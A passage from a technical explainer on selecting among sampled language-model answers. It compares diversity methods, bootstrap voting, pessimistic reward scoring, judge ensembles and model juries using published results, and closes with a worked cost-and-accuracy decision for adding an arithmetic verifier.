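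The evidence that varied prompts help with selection is weaker. Coverage gains persisted when the model judged its own mathematics answers, but a success meant only that at least one of the ten top-scoring answers was correct. Varied prompts did not consistently improve results under majority voting, which works only when the correct answer is the most common one, because variety can make that answer less common.

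*Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) did find that selected accuracy improved when it altered the inputs without changing their meaning and took the model's most likely answer to each version. This method beat temperature sampling both under majority voting and when the model chose among its own answers. The two results come from different models and tasks, so a developer should test varied prompts with the selection rule the system will use.

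### Rejecting repeats and resampling

A system can also reject any candidate that resembles an earlier one and ask for another. Parsa and Rezaei (2026), in *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, used this method to generate criticisms of research papers. DeepSeek V4 Flash produced 512 criticisms of each of ten papers, whose human reviewers had raised 178 distinct issues. Criticisms sampled separately covered 80 of those issues, and only 13% of the criticisms were distinct. When the system rejected repeats and gave the model a list of points to avoid, the criticisms covered 140 of the issues.

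The full method used 96.6 million tokens, compared with 18.7 million for separate sampling. Separate sampling used about 0.23 million tokens per issue found, while the full method used about 1.3 million more for each of the 60 additional issues it found. Much of the increase came from filling the quota of 512. A version that stopped after two rounds with few new criticisms used only 7.5 million tokens. It covered 66% of the issues, weighted by seriousness, compared with 50% for separate sampling and 85% for the full method.

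Choosing from the larger pool was difficult. When Parsa and Rezaei reduced 256 criticisms per paper to 32, a perfect choice would have kept all of the pool's 79% weighted coverage, but selectors that had not seen the human reviews kept only 40% to 44%. The exact figures depend on the language model that matched criticisms to issues. It found 660 matches among 45,568 pairs, while another model with the same threshold found eight.

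Rejecting repeats makes the candidates dependent even for a fixed prompt, so the formulas for separate sampling no longer apply. It also removes the counts that voting uses, because a common answer appears only once. In *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, showing a model its earlier answers consistently improved coverage when the task was to search for evidence but consistently reduced it when the task was to repair software.

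### Candidates from a second policy

A second language model may use different methods and formats and make different mistakes. On 93 papers, Parsa and Rezaei found that 32 criticisms from GPT-5.6 Sol covered 39% of the reviewers' issues and 32 from DeepSeek covered 42%, while together they covered 54%. Part of this gain comes from having twice as many criticisms, but each model found hundreds of issues that the other missed.

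The benefit of adding a second policy depends on a scorer that treats both policies fairly. When Parsa and Rezaei asked GPT-5.6 Sol to select from mixed pools with the models' names removed, it chose its own criticisms 319 times out of 320. A second policy adds almost nothing with such a selector.

More variety also has diminishing returns. *You're Hired* (2026) kept the pool at 32 models and replaced duplicates with distinct models before choosing teams of four. Several selection methods improved at first and then leveled off, and one got worse when all 32 models were different, possibly because the pool then included weak models.

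Mixing policies can increase the harm from false acceptances. Suppose the solve rate is 30%, and a verifier accepts every wrong answer from one policy on a tenth of the prompts. Sampling eight candidates from that policy then gives 88% success. If a second policy has the same weakness on a different tenth and supplies half of each pool, the weakness affects a fifth of the prompts, and success falls to 85%.

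### Voting among bootstrap winners

*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) combines scoring with voting. The method draws m candidates at random from the pool, with replacement, and records the final answer of the highest-scoring one. It repeats this about 10,000 times and returns the most frequent answer. Because it reuses the existing scores, it adds negligible computation.

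The size of each draw, m, must be smaller than the size of the pool, n. If they are equal, the top candidate appears in about 63% of the draws and wins each of them, so the method returns the same answer as best-of-n. Rakhsha and colleagues found that setting m to the square root of n worked nearly as well as the best choice of m.

The procedure amounts to a weighted vote in which the top k candidates together receive a share of

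1 − (1 − k/n)ᵐ

With 64 candidates and draws of eight, the top candidate gets 12% of the vote, the top eight get 66% and the top 16 get 90%.

This vote protects against a rare overrated family but not a common one. Suppose a policy gives one particular wrong answer 5% of the time and the correct answer otherwise, and the scorer ranks the wrong answer above the correct one. Best-of-64 returns the wrong answer 96% of the time. The vote returns it only if the wrong answer appears at least six times in the pool, which happens 10% of the time. If the policy gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, the vote returns it in 99% of pools. A plain majority vote would nearly always be right in both cases, because it ignores the scores.

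Rakhsha and colleagues tested three policies and two reward models on five sets of questions, and their method beat best-of-n in 25 of the 30 combinations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for one policy, Qwen2.5-3B, with the reward model GRM and 128 candidates. The summed-score method adds the scores of all candidates with the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

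| Questions | Best-of-n | Majority vote | Summed scores | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.0 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 66.1 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 69.3 |
| MMLU-Pro chemistry | 49.0 | 52.5 | 53.1 | 56.5 |
| GSM8K | 81.0 | 80.4 | 81.3 | 82.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.7 | 76.2 | 54.9 | 77.4 |

Much of the gain over best-of-n can come from voting alone. The new method's largest improvement on MATH-500 was 11.4 points, with Llama 3.1 8B and another reward model. In that setup, a majority vote gained 9.1 points, and summed scores matched the new method.

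Prompt-wide error may explain why summed scores did poorly on CommonsenseQA. If every score shifts by b, an answer's total shifts by b for each of its copies, so the shift doesn't cancel when answers with different numbers of copies are compared. If ten candidates give one answer and score 0.5 each, and three give another and score 0.9 each, the more common answer wins by 5 to 2.7. If every score is lower by 1, the totals are −5 and −0.3, and the rarer answer wins. Rakhsha and colleagues' method uses only the ranking of the candidates, so a uniform shift doesn't affect it.

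When a wrong answer is the most likely winner, voting among winners almost always returns it, though best-of-n might still find the correct answer by luck. Voting also does worse than best-of-n when the policy rarely solves a problem and the scorer is accurate, because smaller draws are less likely to include a correct candidate. It requires final answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't suit essays.

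An accurate scorer can do much better than a majority vote. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compared the two on Countdown, a number puzzle, using prompts where the pool of 32 candidates contained both right and wrong answers. Majority voting chose a wrong answer 24.7% of the time, compared with 3.1% for a learned verifier.

### Pessimistic scores and smaller pools

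Pessimistic scoring lowers the scores of unusual answers, because a reward model is less reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* trains a small network on ordinary answers from the policy to predict the reward model's internal features. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the score. The method needs no correctness labels, and it adds about as much computation per answer as scoring the answer takes.

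The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best pool size and, after the slash, with 512 candidates. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the small network learned only from answers to GSM8K problems.

| Questions | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 / 71.5 | 82.6 / 81.1 | 81.3 / 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 13.6 / 11.9 |
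| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 / 1.7 | 18.5 / 11.0 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

The penalty nearly eliminated the decline on GSM8K but only reduced it on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. On the two sets outside the network's training data, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most ordinary answer worked best. The reward model evidently scored answers poorly there, and a better one would have helped more than a penalty.

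Pessimism works only against rare families. If 40% of a policy's answers contain an overrated apology, the small network learns to predict such answers well, so they receive almost no penalty. A correct answer that uses an unusual method may receive a large penalty.

Limiting the pool size is simpler. On BIG-Bench Hard, stopping at the best size would have avoided a loss of 15.6 points and saved computation. But a smaller pool has lower coverage, and one limit can't suit both prompts with an overrated family and prompts without one. The developer also has to choose the limit using one set of labeled answers and check it on another, because the best of several noisy estimates is usually too high.

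Another way to rely less on the top scores is to choose at random, giving each candidate a probability proportional to exp(score/T). The choice ranges from best-of-n when T is very small to uniformly random when T is very large. In the theoretical model of *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), where the scorer weighs an answer's features differently from true quality, an intermediate T gives the lowest error. Prompt-wide error cancels because it multiplies every candidate's weight by the same factor. However, the system may pass over a clearly better candidate by chance.

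### Adding scorers

Averaging several scorers reduces only the errors they do not share. Kish's formula applies again, but the correlation is now between two scorers' errors on the same candidate. If five scorers' errors each have variance 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the error of their average has variance 0.6, and adding more such scorers cannot bring it below 0.5.

The rest of the variance, 0.4, appears as disagreement among the scorers, but an error they all share produces no disagreement. Suppose five judges all give 0.9 to the wrong answer 100 in the letter problem. They would give the same scores if the answer deserved 0.9, so the scores can't distinguish the two cases. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that any error common to all the scorers could equally be a difference in true quality, and that only outside evidence, such as working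 out the arithmetic, can separate the two. Penalizing disagreement or taking the lowest score therefore doesn't help against a shared error.

Afrin and Shihab also tested five judges on GSM8K problems, with 32 candidates per problem from a very small model. Selecting by the five judges' average score gave a correct answer on 10.0% of 120 test problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge and 36.7% for a perfect choice. No other way of combining the scores reliably beat the plain average. Over all possible panels, using five judges instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Because only 3% of the small model's attempts were correct, these results may not apply to stronger models.

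Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found even less benefit. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human annotators. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, which makes nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Kohli chose the best judge using the same items, which slightly inflates its measured accuracy. Some of the errors may also reflect sentences on which people disagree.

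Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, got much better results when each model on a panel solved the problem instead of judging the candidates. The candidates were 12 answers from Qwen3-235B, and the panel consisted of that model and three from other developers. The system selected the panel's most common answer.

| Questions | Majority vote in the pool | Qwen scores its own answers | Panel of four models | Perfect choice |
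|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GPQA | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

This test included only 30 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, so the 20-point gain there comes from six problems. The improvement on OlympiadBench, which has 674 problems, is stronger evidence.

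The models in Liu's panel were not much more independent than Kohli's. The correlation between the errors of models from different developers was 0.47, compared with 0.68 for repeated samples from one model. The difference is that when several models get an open mathematics problem wrong, they usually give different answers, so the correct one can still be the most common. With only two or three possible labels, as in Kohli's tests, wrong models often agree. Liu's multiple-choice results support this explanation. The whole panel gave the same wrong answer for 3% of GPQA questions and 14% of MMLU-Pro questions, but for almost none of the competition problems.

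A new scorer's average accuracy therefore matters less than whether it accepts the wrong answers that the current one favors. A panel like Liu's requires a full solution from each model, although a version that consulted all four models only when the first two disagreed used about 2.2 calls per problem on MATH-500. Such a panel can also do worse than its strongest member when the models differ greatly in ability.

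When checking a whole answer is too hard, a system can check individual claims. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the checks most likely to change the winner. If all the leading candidates for the letter problem contain the claim that James writes 12 pages a week, checking it moves their scores together and leaves the choice unchanged. Checking the number of weeks is more useful if that number differs between candidates. In tests on medical images, the method helped when the checks were reliable and the pool contained a correct answer.

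### A worked decision

Suppose a developer samples 16 answers to each mathematics question and has a judge score each one. For a pilot, people label all 1,600 answers to 100 prompts. The judge's top choice is wrong on 29 prompts, and on 28 of them it has the same chatty opening and a faulty method. Scoring the answers a second time almost never changes the winner. The main problem is therefore that the judge overrates a family of similar answers, and repeated scoring would waste money.

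The labels also show that half the prompts have the chatty family and the other half have a trap. On the chatty prompts, 30% of the answers are correct, 5% are chatty and share one wrong result, and the rest are wrong in ways that rarely repeat. The judge ranks the chatty answers first and the correct ones next. On the trap prompts, 25% of the answers are correct, 40% share a tempting wrong result, and the rest are wrong in ways that rarely repeat. The judge ranks the correct answers first and the tempting ones next.

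The developer considers adding a verifier that recomputes the arithmetic and ignores style. To test whether the verifier shares the judge's weakness, the developer runs it on the pilot's 40 chatty answers. It accepts eight of them, and it also accepts 90% of the correct answers. The system would start with the judge's top choice and move down the ranking until the verifier accepts an answer, which takes fewer than two checks per prompt on average.

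The table gives each remedy's expected success if these rates hold on every prompt of the same type and the verifier's errors are independent. The second policy is equally accurate but never gives chatty answers.

| Remedy | Chatty prompts | Trap prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 99% | 71% |
| Limit of nine candidates | 61% | 92% | 77% |
| Majority vote | 96% | 23% | 59% |
| Vote among bootstrap winners, draws of four | 90% | 81% | 85% |
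| Half the pool from a second policy | 67% | 99% | 83% |
| Arithmetic verifier | 85% | 98% | 91% |
| Verifier that accepts every chatty answer | 44% | 98% | 71% |

A majority vote is the best remedy on the chatty prompts but by far the worst on the trap prompts, where it makes the most common error more likely to be chosen. The arithmetic verifier succeeds most often overall. But forty chatty answers are a small sample, and the developer used the same labels to choose the remedy and to produce the forecast.

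The developer therefore fixes the procedure and compares it with ordinary best-of-16 on 400 new prompts. People label only the selected answers, without knowing which method chose them. Suppose the verifier turns a wrong result into a correct one on 84 prompts and does the reverse on four. The gain is 80/400, or 20 points, with a standard error of

√(84 + 4 − 80²/400) / 400 = 2.1 points

The 95% interval is about 16 to 24 points, which agrees with the forecast, so the developer can adopt the verifier. A gain near zero would have suggested that the verifier accepts the chatty answers on new prompts. The developer could then have tried the vote among bootstrap winners, which needs no second scorer, and tested it on another set of new prompts.
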